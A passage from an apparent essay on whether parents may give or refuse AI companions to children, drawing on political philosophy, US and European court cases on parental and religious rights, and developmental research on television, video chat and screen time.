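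Adults' freedom to live by their convictions doesn't usually include directing someone else's life by them. As Swift says, a believer may press his faith on other adults, but his children are a captive audience. Galston can answer that he already treats the child as a separate person. But then we have to settle the hard cases by appeal to her separateness, and the value of her parents' self-expression is little help in working out how far that separateness limits what they may do.

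### The state's share

If parents are trustees, their duties have to be reasonably clear, and somebody has to enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises both as problems for the idea that parents should choose as the child would if she could. Guessing what an adult in a coma would want is hard, and guessing for a two-year-old is harder, because she has never made the kind of choice that would give us a clue. The state is the obvious enforcer, but that role gives officials a say in what is good for the child.

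Amy Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & Democratic Education*, divides authority over education among parents, teachers and the public, because a democracy has to bring up people who can govern it. Sherry (1988), in *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*, a review of Gutmann's main book on the subject, quotes her argument that education shouldn't be left to families alone because children "are members of both families and states". Gutmann argues that citizens should decide about education democratically, even though they will sometimes decide badly, within two limits. The first, which she calls nonrepression, is that nobody may use education to stifle rational thought about different ways of life. The second is that every child who can learn must get the education she needs to take part in politics. Parents can still pass on their own idea of a good life, but a racist father, for example,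 can't be the only person who decides what his son learns.

Galston warns that the more a state demands of a good citizen, the more it must intrude. He retells Rousseau's story of a Spartan mother who hears that all five of her sons have died in battle, asks only about the victory, and hurries to thank the gods. Gutmann does not ask for that kind of devotion, but parents who prize obedience and want little to do with politics will still find her principle of nonrepression intrusive, even if a majority voted for it.

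Humanum Review's *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights* argues that parents' authority comes from the nature of the parent-child relationship, which is morally prior to any government, and not from the state. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out the state limiting that authority. The state doesn't create friendships either, but it still prosecutes people who assault their friends.

### Shaping values and conferring advantages

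Parents shape a child's values when they influence what she comes to care about, and they confer an advantage when they improve her chances relative to other children's. The distinction matters because the two can give different people grounds for complaint. If parents bring up their daughter to despise people who work with their hands, both she and those people can complain. If they pay for a private tutor, she has no complaint, but a classmate who loses a university place to her may have one.

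Brighouse and Swift protect the things parents do as part of a loving relationship, even when these give a child better chances. Parents who talk with their son over supper probably improve his vocabulary, and nobody should stop them. But their relationship with him doesn't depend on private schooling or a large inheritance, so they can't defend these just by saying they are his parents. The philosopher Sarah Stroud disagrees in *Egalitarian Family Values?* (2015), a critique of the book. Her family bought a farmhouse with a bequest from her mother-in-law, and she finds it impossible to accept that her mother-in-law had no right to leave the money. Brighouse and Swift ask whether she would find it equally impossible to accept a tax that put the farmhouse out of reach. They also allow that people may have a general freedom to benefit whomever they like, including their children.

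Suppose Nora, who is ten, asks her AI companion whether she should have lied to a friend, and then gets help with fractions in the same conversation. The first answer may shape her values, and the second may put her ahead of children who have no such help. If her parents talked with her about the lie over supper, they could defend that as part of their life with her. They can't defend the companion's help with fractions in this way, because they would be just as close to her without it. So a state that taxed companions, or gave one to every child, would not be interfering with the parent-child relationship merely because it reduced Nora's lead.

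### What follows for Nora and Felix

On Vallentyne's account, both sets of parents are probably within their rights. Parents owe a child an upbringing good enough to justify their role as parents, not the best possible one. Felix's parents may keep a companion away from him, just as they may turn away a babysitter. They would lose this right only if companions became something a child is entitled to, like secondary schooling.

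On Brighouse and Swift's view, Nora misses nothing she needs from her father if the rabbit tells her a story while he cooks in the evening. But if by fourteen she takes every worry to her companion and hardly speaks to her parents, they have let go of the relationship that justifies their authority. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), nine of the ten parents feared that pretend play with AI could weaken children's bonds with their parents and other people. The group was very small, and their fears don't show what actually happens. Felix's parents can easily justify their authority when he is three, but it is harder when he is sixteen, because Swift thinks that parents should by then be helping a child to separate from them and trust his own judgement.

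Clayton would look at the parents' aims. He would not object if Nora's parents only wanted her to have fun and practise talking. But if they raised her to believe that friendship with a machine is as good as friendship with a person, they would be enrolling her in a contested ideal. Felix's parents would be doing the same if they raised him to despise such friendships. Either child might later regret the upbringing. Clayton's argument fits Nora's regret better, because it forbids parents to make a child serve ends that she later rejects, and parents who merely leave something out of a childhood have not done that.

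Galston's presumption helps parents who act from conviction. If Felix's parents belong to a church that teaches that only creatures with souls can be friends, they live by that teaching when they refuse him an AI companion. Nora's parents may believe just as deeply that she should grow up at ease with AI. But if they bought the rabbit to keep her quiet in the car, expressive liberty gives them little support.

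Gutmann would ask whether each child learns to weigh different ways of life and to take part in politics. A decent school can teach both children these things. A company that used Nora's companion to steer her away from political views it disliked would violate the principle of nonrepression, which applies to private groups as well as the state. Felix needs to know enough about companions to vote on laws about them, though he can learn that without having one.

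### Leaving part of the job to a company

All parents need rest and leave some of a child's upbringing to other people. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* lists relief for parents as one attraction of toys that entertain children tirelessly and tell them personalised bedtime stories. Vallentyne expects that childrearing rights may sometimes be best divided among parents, grandparents and officials, if the whole arrangement is in the child's best interest. But parents can't authorise others to do what they may not do themselves. If Clayton is right that a mother may not set out to make her son a believer, she may not get a church or a program to do it for her.

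Gutmann says that a government can privatise the work of schools and police forces, but not the responsibility for their public purpose. Something similar seems true of parents. If a nanny frightens the children with stories about hell, their mother can't just blame the nanny. She has to find out about it, stop it, and dismiss the nanny if necessary.

Parents can supervise a nanny fairly easily. The children talk at supper, and their mother can have a word with the nanny or dismiss her, though the children may miss her badly. A boarding school takes over much more of a childhood, and parents may hear little for weeks. They rely on inspectors, other teachers and other families to notice if something is wrong. A church openly sets out to form a child's convictions, so Clayton would object to it before he objected to the nanny. But it usually teaches what the parents already believe, and they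 can attend services and listen.

Parents would find it harder to supervise a lifelong companion. They could read the record, but nobody can keep up with sixteen years of conversation, and a fourteen-year-old should be able to complain about her parents without their reading it. Better design could make correction easier. *PACEE* (2025), a study of AI support for parents who talk with young children about emotions, recommends that such systems explain their suggestions and let parents question or adjust them. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Muslim families in Bangladesh, describes a woman who feared emotional dependence and let her family use AI, but tried to configure how it dealt with them. Another participant's family noticed mistakes in some Quranic verses and realised that AI might have generated them. Someone would probably correct an imam who misquoted a verse, but a child alone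 with a companion might never learn of the mistake.

The company's motives matter too. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the law professor Clare Huntington writes that most companies developing companions mainly want to make money by commercialising relationships. Nannies and boarding schools also charge, but a nanny doesn't normally earn more because a child can't bear to be without her. A company that sells subscriptions may earn more from that attachment. If Nora's parents cancelled when she was ten, they would take away a companion she had talked to since she was two.

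Swift calls parents "a standing threat" to their children's independence, because children love them and want to please them. This is one good argument for giving a child a confidant whom her parents don't control. An aunt who lives differently can help, and perhaps an AI companion could too. But the more closely Nora's parents supervise her companion, the less it can help her think independently of them, and if they don't supervise it, she depends on the company that provides it instead.

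Nora's parents may therefore let the rabbit tell her stories or practise Portuguese with her, as they might let a nanny do. They should not rely on it to comfort her whenever she cries or to teach her right from wrong, because Brighouse and Swift's case for having parents rests largely on those parts of a parent's job. Galston's argument would not help them either, since parents who left these things to a companion's standard character would be passing on the company's values instead of their own.

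## What do Wisconsin v. Yoder and later cases let parents refuse?

Parents who don't want their child to have an AI companion can choose not to buy one. They need legal help only if someone else, most likely a school that uses companions in class, gives the child one. American parents would then rely on court cases about families who refused something the state required of their children. None involved AI. The central case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), was about parents refusing two years of high school for their children.

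### The Amish fathers

Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy lived in Green County, Wisconsin, and belonged to Amish congregations, whose members keep apart from modern life and mostly farm. In 1968 they kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, at home after the eighth grade, although state law required children to attend school until sixteen. A county court fined each father five dollars. Wisconsin's supreme court sided with the fathers, and the state took the case to the United States Supreme Court.

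The fathers accepted elementary school because an Amish farmer has to read the Bible and deal with his neighbours. They objected to high school because it would teach their children to value competition and worldly success, and would take them away from home while they were learning adult Amish work. One expert testified that compulsory high school might eventually destroy the Old Order Amish church in the United States. According to the civics website Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, another expert praised the Amish method of "learning through doing", and the court records showed no Amish who had committed crimes, received public assistance or been unemployed.

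Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the Court's opinion, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The objection must be religious. The Amish would have had no case if they had merely rejected modern values, as Henry David Thoreau did when he went to live at Walden Pond.
2. The law must seriously burden the religion. High school would substantially interfere with an Amish child's religious development, and the law compelled the fathers to act against their faith.
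3. The state must then show an interest of the highest order that it can't serve in another way. It isn't enough that the law treats everyone alike.
4. The court must ask what the state would lose by excusing these particular families, rather than what it would lose if nobody went to school.

Wisconsin said it needed citizens who could take part in politics and support themselves. Burger accepted both aims, but doubted that one or two more years of school would do much for either, since the Amish had supported themselves for nearly three centuries and trained their teenagers at home. Wisconsin also worried about children who would later leave the community. Burger called this speculative, and thought that someone who had learned to farm and work hard would find a job. He warned that few other religious groups could make as strong a case.

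Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case much closer, as Morgan (1986) recounts in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*. White pointed out that many Amish children leave the faith and then have to make their way like everyone else. He would have voted differently if the fathers had refused all schooling.

### What the children wanted

Justice William O. Douglas thought the Court should have heard from the children. An Amish child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", he wrote, and parents who took her out of school could permanently prevent that. Frieda Yoder had testified that she didn't want to go to high school, so Douglas agreed that the state couldn't punish her father. He dissented in the cases of the other two fathers, whose children had not testified. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, quotes his statement that children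 "have constitutionally protectible interests". Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children disagreed with their parents.

Stewart was right about the record, but nobody had asked two of the children for their views. Asking might not have helped much, because a fifteen-year-old would find it hard to contradict her father in court while he faced a fine. Koganzon, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, is sceptical of lawsuits about pupils' rights in general, and sees behind them "adults standing offstage" who want courts to endorse their own ideas about childrearing. The risk of adult influence seems a better reason to question a child privately and carefully than to decide her future without asking her.

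### Feinberg and two later critics

Feinberg's 1980 essay discusses *Yoder* alongside the earlier *State v. Garber* (1966), in which the Kansas Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Amish father who had kept his daughter out of high school. Feinberg thought the argument against exempting the Amish had to rest on the children's own right to an open future.

Feinberg objected to Burger's claim that a year or two of high school might be necessary to prepare a child for modern life, but not for life in a separate farming community. The claim assumes that the child will stay in the community, which Feinberg thought she should be able to decide for herself. Yet he didn't think the result was clearly wrong. He thought ten years of mostly elementary schooling would hardly open more careers than eight, and that forcing Amish teenagers into high school could do real damage to their community.

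In *Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom* (1996), Arneson and Shapiro argue that the Court decided *Yoder* wrongly. They too see parents as trustees, with no religious claim to direct another person's life. In their view, children need to learn to think critically about the way of life they grow up in, and they can begin to do so in adolescence. An Amish adult can also vote, so other citizens have a stake in what she has learned. Arneson and Shapiro don't think a community's good conduct answers these objections, since a child could grow up peaceful and hard-working without ever having been able to consider another life.

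Their argument is stronger in principle than as a defence of Wisconsin's law. On the threshold reading of the right to an open future, a critic has to show that missing those two years of school left Amish teenagers without an adequate ability to choose, or without adequate options. That depends partly on how people who leave the Amish fare as adults. But Arneson and Shapiro identify a real fault in the substantial interference test, which measures how far a school disrupts the parents' plans for the child. The better a school introduces a girl to other ways of life, the more her parents have to complain of, even though she may have gained what she needed.

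### The general rule and its exceptions

Burger built on two older decisions. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a teacher who had taught a ten-year-old to read German, and in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) it struck down an Oregon law requiring nearly all children to attend public schools. But in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) it upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness whose nine-year-old niece had offered religious magazines for sale on the street at night. The Court reasoned that adults' freedom to become martyrs does not allow them to make martyrs of their children.

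Lawyers call the demanding test in *Yoder* strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its rule is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts people no more than that interest requires. Governments often lose under this test. They nearly always win under the rational basis test, which requires only a legitimate aim and a sensible means of pursuing it, so the judges' choice of test may decide a case.

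In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court made the easy test the usual one. Two drug counsellors had lost their jobs for taking peyote in a Native American ceremony, and the state denied them unemployment benefits. The Court held that a neutral law that applies to everyone needs no special justification when it incidentally burdens religion, but it kept *Yoder* as an exception.

The exception seemed to have little force in ordinary classrooms. In *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), a federal appeals court rejected the claims of Tennessee families who objected on religious grounds to their schools' reading textbooks, including stories about women who achieved things outside the home. The judges held that a school doesn't burden a child's religion merely by having her read about ideas her parents reject.

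### The storybooks in Maryland

In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added five storybooks with gay and transgender characters to English lessons for children aged about five to eleven. One of them, *Prince & Knight*, ends with two men marrying. Schools at first excused children whose parents objected. The board stopped this in 2023 because so many parents had opted their children out that the absences were disrupting classes. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025).

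Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a school burdens parents' religion when its teaching poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. Judges have to consider the parents' beliefs, the lesson, the child's age, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures children to agree. Alito thought the storybooks celebrated one view of marriage and gender. The board had also suggested that if a child said a girl could not become a boy, the teacher should call the comment hurtful.

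Lower courts had dismissed *Yoder* as a special case about the Amish. Alito answered that the Amish needed exceptional evidence because they wanted to leave school altogether, whereas parents who object to a few lessons need less. A rule that imposes the same kind of burden as the one in *Yoder* must pass strict scrutiny, even if it is neutral and applies to everybody. The board failed that test because it already excused children from other things, including sex education.

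The Court also rejected the argument that the parents could use private schools or correct the lessons at home. It said that the state can't make free education conditional on parents accepting a burden on their religion, and that many families can't afford an alternative. One mother, whose daughter has Down syndrome, expected to pay at least $25,000 a year to replace what the public schools had provided. The parents won only advance notice of the lessons and permission to keep their children out of them while the case continued, with no control over what other children read.

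Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, said that the majority had invented a right to avoid exposure to disagreeable ideas. She read *Yoder* as a case about the state compelling fathers to do something their religion forbade. She also cited *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), in which a father believed that the government's use of a Social Security number would rob his daughter's spirit. He lost because the Constitution did not require the government to run its own affairs as he thought best for her. Sotomayor warned that parents could now object to a picture book about women scientists, and that poorer school districts might drop any book that could provoke a lawsuit.

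Alito and Sotomayor both quote the same page of Burger's opinion, which says that the law compelled the fathers to act against their beliefs and also that it endangered the children's religious development. Burger didn't need to separate the two because both were true of the Amish. Sotomayor is right that Alito's test has no clear limit, but her distinction between exposure and compulsion is hard to apply to six-year-olds, who can't easily hear a teacher's opinion without adopting it. Children's age matters even more with an AI companion, which can also reply to what they say.

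### Secrets and vaccines

In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how far the revived test reached. Parents challenged California policies that let schools tell them about a child's gender transition at school only if the child agreed. One couple learned of their daughter's transition from a doctor, after she had attempted suicide. On 2 March 2026 the Court let an order against the policies take effect for the parents while the appeals continued. It found that the religious parents would probably win under *Yoder* and *Mahmoud*, and that the policies intruded on their rights more than the storybooks in *Mahmoud* had.

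Parents without religious objections also won, relying on the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, from which the Court had derived the parental rights in *Meyer* and *Pierce*. The Court said those rights include taking part in decisions about a child's mental health. Justice Amy Coney Barrett stressed that the ruling was preliminary, but Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, doubted that anyone would read it that way.

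*Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents* (Keaveney, 2026) describes the dispute as one between parents who want to pass on their values and transgender children who want to declare their own identities. Douglas would surely have wanted to know more about what those children feared would happen if their parents found out. The majority trusted the parents and left the state to protect children from abuse through its existing power to enforce child-abuse laws.

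Parents who object to vaccines have had less success in court. West Virginia requires schoolchildren to have certain vaccinations and allows medical but not religious exemptions. Anthony and Krystle Perry sought a religious exemption for their daughter, who attended an online school. In *Perry v. Marteney*, Judge Wilkinson (2026) and one colleague on the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on 8 April 2026. Wilkinson wrote that a vaccination rule protects public health and does not teach children anything hostile to their parents' faith. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented because he thought an exemption would hardly affect the spread of disease, as it would treat online pupils like others who don't physically attend school. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative Christian legal organisation, has published the September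 2026 petition asking the Supreme Court to review the decision.

New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, during the worst American measles outbreak in over twenty-five years, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, rejected the schools' and parents' claims in March 2025. The Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider them in light of *Mahmoud*. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), decided on 30 June, the Second Circuit rejected the claims again.

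The Amish parents argued that vaccination burdened them more than the storybooks had burdened the families in Maryland, because a parent can answer a story at home but nobody can undo an injection. The judges replied that they had to compare the kind of burden, not its size. A heavy fine may hurt someone more than a night in jail, but it is not imprisonment. Under the vaccination law, the state did not tell children what to believe or use teachers to replace their parents in shaping their faith, so the law did not impose the kind of burden that triggers strict scrutiny. The parents conceded that the law passed the rational basis test.

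Oddly, this distinction may make it easier for parents to keep a child from hearing a story about a wedding than to refuse an irreversible medical procedure such as vaccination. But unlike skipping a storybook, refusing a vaccine can expose other people to disease. Nearly all the pupils at the Amish schools were unvaccinated, according to the complaint, and the Second Circuit noted that diseases such as measles and polio had recently spread in some Amish communities.

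### Religious parents and a companion in class

Suppose Felix's school gives every six-year-old an AI companion, and the children spend fifteen minutes each morning telling it how they feel. Felix's parents, whose church teaches that only creatures with souls can be friends, ask the school to excuse him, and the school refuses.

Felix's parents would have a good case under *Mahmoud*. Felix is very young, the companion talks with him about feelings and friendship, and the school asks him to treat it as a friend, which his church says it cannot be. Their case would be stronger if the companion corrected him when he repeated what they had taught him. They would not need to show three centuries of religious history, as the Amish did in *Yoder*, because they want him excused from one activity, not from school.

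The companion says something different to each child, so proving what it says would be harder than quoting a storybook. But the Court let the Maryland parents rely on the board's instructions without waiting to see how teachers used the books. It added that parents can't be expected to learn what happened from a small child. Felix's parents could likewise rely on the written instructions the school or the company gave the companion, if they could get them.

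The school would then have to pass strict scrutiny. It could say that children benefit from talking about their feelings, but it would have to explain why Felix couldn't do that with a teacher. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the majority in *Mahmoud*, added that a lesson's newness counts against the claim that children need it, and a companion is newer than any of the storybooks. The school also couldn't defeat the request by using the companion in every subject, because Alito and Thomas both rejected the idea that a board may design lessons so that opting out is impractical.

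Felix's parents would probably fail if they objected to a program that only drilled spelling. They might sincerely believe that all AI is idolatrous, just as the Amish parents sincerely objected to vaccines, but the program would not pressure Felix to believe anything. They would be even less likely to stop the school from using AI to plan its timetable, because their position would be much like that of the father in *Bowen*. A reading tutor that greets Felix by name, remembers his dog and tells him it missed him over the weekend is a harder case. It teaches no doctrine about friendship, but it may persuade a six-year-old that he has made a friend.

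### Parents with no religious objection

Suppose a neighbour's daughter is in Felix's class. Her parents aren't religious, but they have read about children who become attached to chatbots, and they want her to learn friendship from people. They share Felix's parents' worry, but they can't rely on *Yoder*, because Burger expressly excluded objections like Thoreau's.

They would have to rely on due process instead. *Pierce* protects their right to choose a private school, but federal appeals courts have generally held that it doesn't let parents choose what a public school teaches. *Mirabelli* may help them if the school used the companion to look after the girl's mental health and kept worrying conversations from them. They could then argue that the school had shut them out of decisions that the Court said belong partly to parents. The ruling would help them very little if the school told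 them everything and the companion only taught fractions.

Kagan noted in her dissent that the religious claim was unnecessary because the due process claim protected every objecting parent. Barrett described the due process right more narrowly, as taking part in significant decisions about a child's mental health. So secular parents' chances of refusing a classroom companion depend a good deal on whether judges see a daily talk about feelings as a lesson or as a kind of care.

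It is hard to justify treating the two families so differently, although the Constitution's special protection for the free exercise of religion explains the legal difference. The girl needs human friends as much as Felix does, and her parents' reasons are no less serious. Galston's expressive liberty would cover both families. Legislators and school boards can remove the inequality without waiting for the courts. Maryland already let parents withdraw children from sex education for any reason, and Alito mentioned that Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Arizona allow broad opt-outs from parts of the curriculum. A school could do the same for AI companions, and then it would not have to judge parents' religious beliefs.

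A parent's decision to opt out doesn't settle what the child wants. If Felix were sixteen and wanted to join a class project that used companions, the courts would still look mainly to his parents' rights. That would leave Douglas's question to the school as a practical matter, and it could at least ask Felix what he thinks before sending him to the library.

### Parents who want what the law forbids

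Suppose instead that a state bans AI companions for children under sixteen, and Nora's parents want to buy the stuffed rabbit anyway. Like the Amish fathers, they ask the state to leave their family alone. But here the state is keeping something from Nora, not exposing her to something that threatens her parents' beliefs.

*Meyer* is the best precedent for parents who want companions for their children, because Nebraska had also forbidden something parents wanted for a child. The Court thought knowing German was plainly harmless and that the state had shown no emergency that could justify the ban. A state that banned companions would argue that they are harmful, so the outcome would depend largely on the evidence. The state could also cite *Prince*, in which the Court let a state stop children from selling on the street even when an adult relative was with them and the purpose was religious.

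The Court has recently shown little interest in extending parental rights in this direction. When Tennessee banned certain medical treatments for transgender minors, parents argued that the decision was theirs, citing some of the same precedents as the parents in *Mirabelli*. Kagan points out that the Court declined to consider this argument and heard only their equal protection claim. It then upheld the ban. Perhaps the cases differ because California concealed something from parents, while Tennessee regulated medicine. Still, parents who ask to know what a school is doing with their child currently have a better chance of winning than parents who ask for a product or treatment that the state has prohibited.

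A religious reason would help Nora's parents only if the ban were not neutral or not generally applicable. If a church offered a companion to teach children their catechism, and the ban covered every companion, the church would have no better claim to an exemption than the counsellors who took peyote. Parents could still teach the catechism themselves. Under *Miller*, a law is not generally applicable if officials have discretion to decide whose reasons for an exemption are good enough, or if it permits secular conduct that undermines its purpose at least as much as the religious conduct it forbids.

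So if the state banned the catechism companion but allowed a cartoon character that chatted with children all evening, the church would have a strong complaint. The state could more easily defend an exception for a companion that a doctor prescribes to a child with a speech disorder. The Second Circuit accepted New York's medical exemption because it served the law's aim of protecting health, had objective criteria and had to be renewed every year. Nora's parents, or the company, might also argue that a ban restricts speech, which would involve a different set of cases.

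### A German family

American parents can refuse much more than parents in some other democracies. Fritz and Marianna Konrad, a Christian couple in Germany, wanted to teach their two children at home because they objected to sex education and stories about witches and dwarfs, among other things. German law requires children to attend school, and the authorities refused an exemption. In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the family's complaint without a full hearing.

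The German courts had said that children should meet people who think differently, and that society has an interest in preventing separate communities from forming. They also thought the Konrad children were too young to foresee what home education would mean for them. The European judges found this reasonable. European countries disagree about home education, so the judges left Germany some room to decide for itself. They also noted that the parents could still teach their religion after school and at weekends, an argument Alito rejected in *Mahmoud*.

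German courts can also refuse to excuse children from individual lessons. In 2013 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against Jehovah's Witnesses who wanted their son excused from a class showing of *Krabat*, a film about black magic. If Felix's family lived in Freiburg, a court would probably tell his parents that he could attend the morning talk with the companion and discuss it with them at home. They would have a stronger case if they argued that the companion was trying to convert him to a particular view of life, because the European Court has long held that state schools may inform pupils but must not indoctrinate them.

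## What does research on early television and screens show?

If a state banned AI companions for children, a court might ask for evidence that they do harm. Nobody has followed a child with one into adulthood, so the longest-running research available is on older media. Psychologists and economists have studied children and television for decades, and more recently tablets and video chat. An AI companion such as a talking stuffed rabbit has no screen, but like a television it speaks to a child and takes up time she might spend with people. Unlike a television, it also answers her, so it is uncertain how much of the older research still applies.

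### Learning from people and from recordings

Young babies can hear the differences between the speech sounds of any language. Between six and twelve months, they lose much of this ability for languages they don't hear. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu tested whether hearing a little Mandarin could prevent the loss in American nine-month-olds. Over four weeks, the babies attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which native Mandarin speakers read to them, played with toys, made eye contact and used their names. A control group had the same sessions in English.

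Each baby then heard one Mandarin syllable repeated. If the baby turned its head when the syllable changed to a similar one, it saw a toy bear bang a drum. Babies who had met the Mandarin speakers were right 65.7 per cent of the time, and the control group 56.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The first group did about as well as babies raised in Taiwan.

In a second experiment, other babies were given the same material by the same speakers on a DVD, either with video or as sound only. They learned nothing measurable, although they heard 50% more syllables than the babies in the live sessions. The voices on the DVD were also human, so the difference isn't explained by Kuhl's statement, in a University of Washington announcement, that babies learn these sounds "only if the language is produced by a human". The recordings lacked a person in the room who reacted to the baby, and the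 experiment can't separate the effect of the person's presence from the effect of the reactions.

The babies also paid less attention to the recordings. Observers rated their attention at 3.5 out of 5 for the live Mandarin speakers, 2.8 for the video and 1.5 for sound alone. Only ten babies completed the live Mandarin sessions and the test, and the babies were not randomly assigned to live or recorded sessions, which belonged to separate experiments. Babies can sometimes learn from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites one study in which babies became better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and another in which one-year-olds learned foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home.

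### When the screen answers

A contingent response is a reply whose timing and content depend on what the child has just done. When a girl points at a dog and her father says "Yes, a dog!", he responds contingently. A cartoon character who asks a question, waits three seconds and says "That's right!" only seems to, because it would say the same thing whatever the child did. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, a review of research on social interaction and language, describes Kuhl's later idea that the social brain acts as a gate for language learning. In this account, a partner directs the baby's attention and supplies the right information at the right moment.

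If Kuhl is right about the gate, young children might learn words from a live person on a screen. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested this in *Skype Me!* (2014) with 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. An adult taught them made-up verbs, such as "meeping" for turning a toy in an unusual way. Some children met the adult in person, some talked to her by video chat, and the rest watched a recording of her video chat with another child, as *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* explains. The children then saw two clips side by side and had to find the one that showed "meeping".

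The children learned about as well by video chat as in person, and much better than from the recording. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2013), Hirsh-Pasek concluded that young children learn language badly when "merely parked in front of screen media". However, the groups were small, and the recording showed an adult pausing and reacting to somebody else, which may confuse a toddler more than a programme made for viewers. The test also took place on a screen, so the children didn't have to use the new verbs in the room around them.

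In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) gave 176 toddlers of similar ages a harder task. An adult, either in the room or on a screen, looked into a bucket and called the hidden object a "modi", while another unfamiliar object lay in plain view in a clear bin. She either responded to the child or kept to a script. The toddlers then had four chances to pick the "modi". Both age groups did better than chance when a responsive adult was in the room, but not when the adult was on a screen, whether she responded or not.

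This result seems to count against the benefit of contingent response, but only weakly. The two-year-olds averaged 2.6 correct choices with the responsive adult in the room and 2.2 with the responsive adult on screen, compared with 2 expected from guessing. The differences among the two-year-olds' groups were not statistically significant. The children also heard the word only four times, compared with twelve in *Skype Me!*, and were not introduced to the adult on screen.

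Troseth and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which two-year-olds followed directions about three times as often from a person in the room as from the same person on television. The gap disappeared when the person on the screen first spent five minutes playing "Simon Says" with the child and chatting about the family pet. Toddlers also learned more from video chat when an adult beside them joined in. It probably helps when the person on the screen responds to the child, but a toddler may first have to discover that this person is talking to her.

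Most screen research leaves out contingent response. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* points out that the faces researchers show to babies almost never adapt to what the baby does. A baby's failure to learn from a fixed recording is therefore weak evidence about whether it could learn from a machine that responds. An AI toy also has a body, so a child who learned the word "ear" from it could touch the ear rather than match a flat picture to a real object.

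But in all these experiments, the child's partner was a person who could see what the child was looking at and guess what was puzzling. A program might answer quickly and still misunderstand the child, and only studies of children with AI toys can show how often that happens. A machine that answers may also hold a child's attention longer than a cartoon does, so if time with machines does harm, its answers could increase both the harm and the learning.

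### Following thousands of children

Laboratory experiments show what a child can learn in a few sessions, but researchers have to follow large groups for years to find out whether children who watch a lot develop differently. Madigan, Browne and colleagues followed 2,441 children in Calgary, Canada, for *Association Between Screen Time and Children’s Performance on a Developmental Screening Test* (2019). When the children were two, three and five, their mothers reported how many hours the children spent on screens and filled in a questionnaire about skills such as talking, moving and solving problems.

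The researchers tested whether children who watched more than their own average later scored below their own average. This method controls for stable differences between families, such as lasting poverty. Children who watched more at two scored slightly lower at three (a standardised effect of −0.06), and the effect from three to five was −0.08. Low scores did not predict more screen time later. The method can't control for changes such as a divorce or a parent's illness, and mothers reported both the screen time and the information used to score their children.

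An effect of −0.06 means that roughly twelve extra hours of screens a week went with a score about a third of a point lower, on a scale that runs to 60. That difference is too small to predict much about one child. If screens caused all of it and scores follow a bell curve, then in a hundred pairs of three-year-olds who were alike except that one had watched twelve more hours a week, the child who watched more would have the lower score in about 52 pairs and the higher score in about 48. A shift this small can still matter to a country with millions of toddlers, because it may push some of them below the score at which children need help.

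Takahashi, Obara and colleagues (2023), in *Screen Time at Age 1 Year and Communication and Problem-Solving Developmental Delay*, found a much larger association among 7,097 children in north-eastern Japan. Of the 290 children who had at least four hours of screens a day at age one, 43 had a communication delay at age two, compared with 119 of the 3,440 who had less than an hour. The odds of a delay (the number of children with a delay divided by the number without) were almost five times as high in the group with more screen time. At age four they were still more than two and a half times as high.

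Yet 85 per cent of the heaviest viewers had no communication delay at age two, and a third of all children with a delay had watched less than an hour a day. The questionnaire only identifies children who need a closer look, so a "delay" is not a diagnosis. After the researchers accounted for family differences, the heaviest viewers were also no more likely than other children to have a clear delay in gross motor skills, such as walking.

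Those family differences create a problem called confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. On average, the mothers of the heaviest viewers were younger, poorer and less educated, and they more often had postnatal depression. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result for communication at age two, which is somewhat reassuring. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. If adults in a household rarely talk and the television is always on, the lack of conversation could delay a child's speech, and researchers could wrongly attribute the delay to television.

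Reverse causation is also possible, meaning that the outcome, or an early form of it, produces the supposed cause. A one-year-old who dislikes books and cries for hours may get more television because it calms him. Takahashi and colleagues did not measure the children's development at age one, so they can't rule this out, and they suggest it may explain some of their results. *Toddler Screen Time* found that children in its autism group at preschool age had already averaged about an hour and a half of screens at eighteen months, twice as much as the comparison group. Autism is strongly influenced by genes, so early signs of it may well have led parents to use screens more.

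Within the same family, television may affect a child's development, and the child's development may affect how much television they watch. *Screen Time and Developmental Performance Among Children at 1-3 Years of Age* (Yamamoto, Mezawa and colleagues, 2023) studied 57,980 Japanese children and found that more television at ages one and two preceded lower developmental scores a year later. When mothers were in psychological distress, lower scores were also associated with more television.

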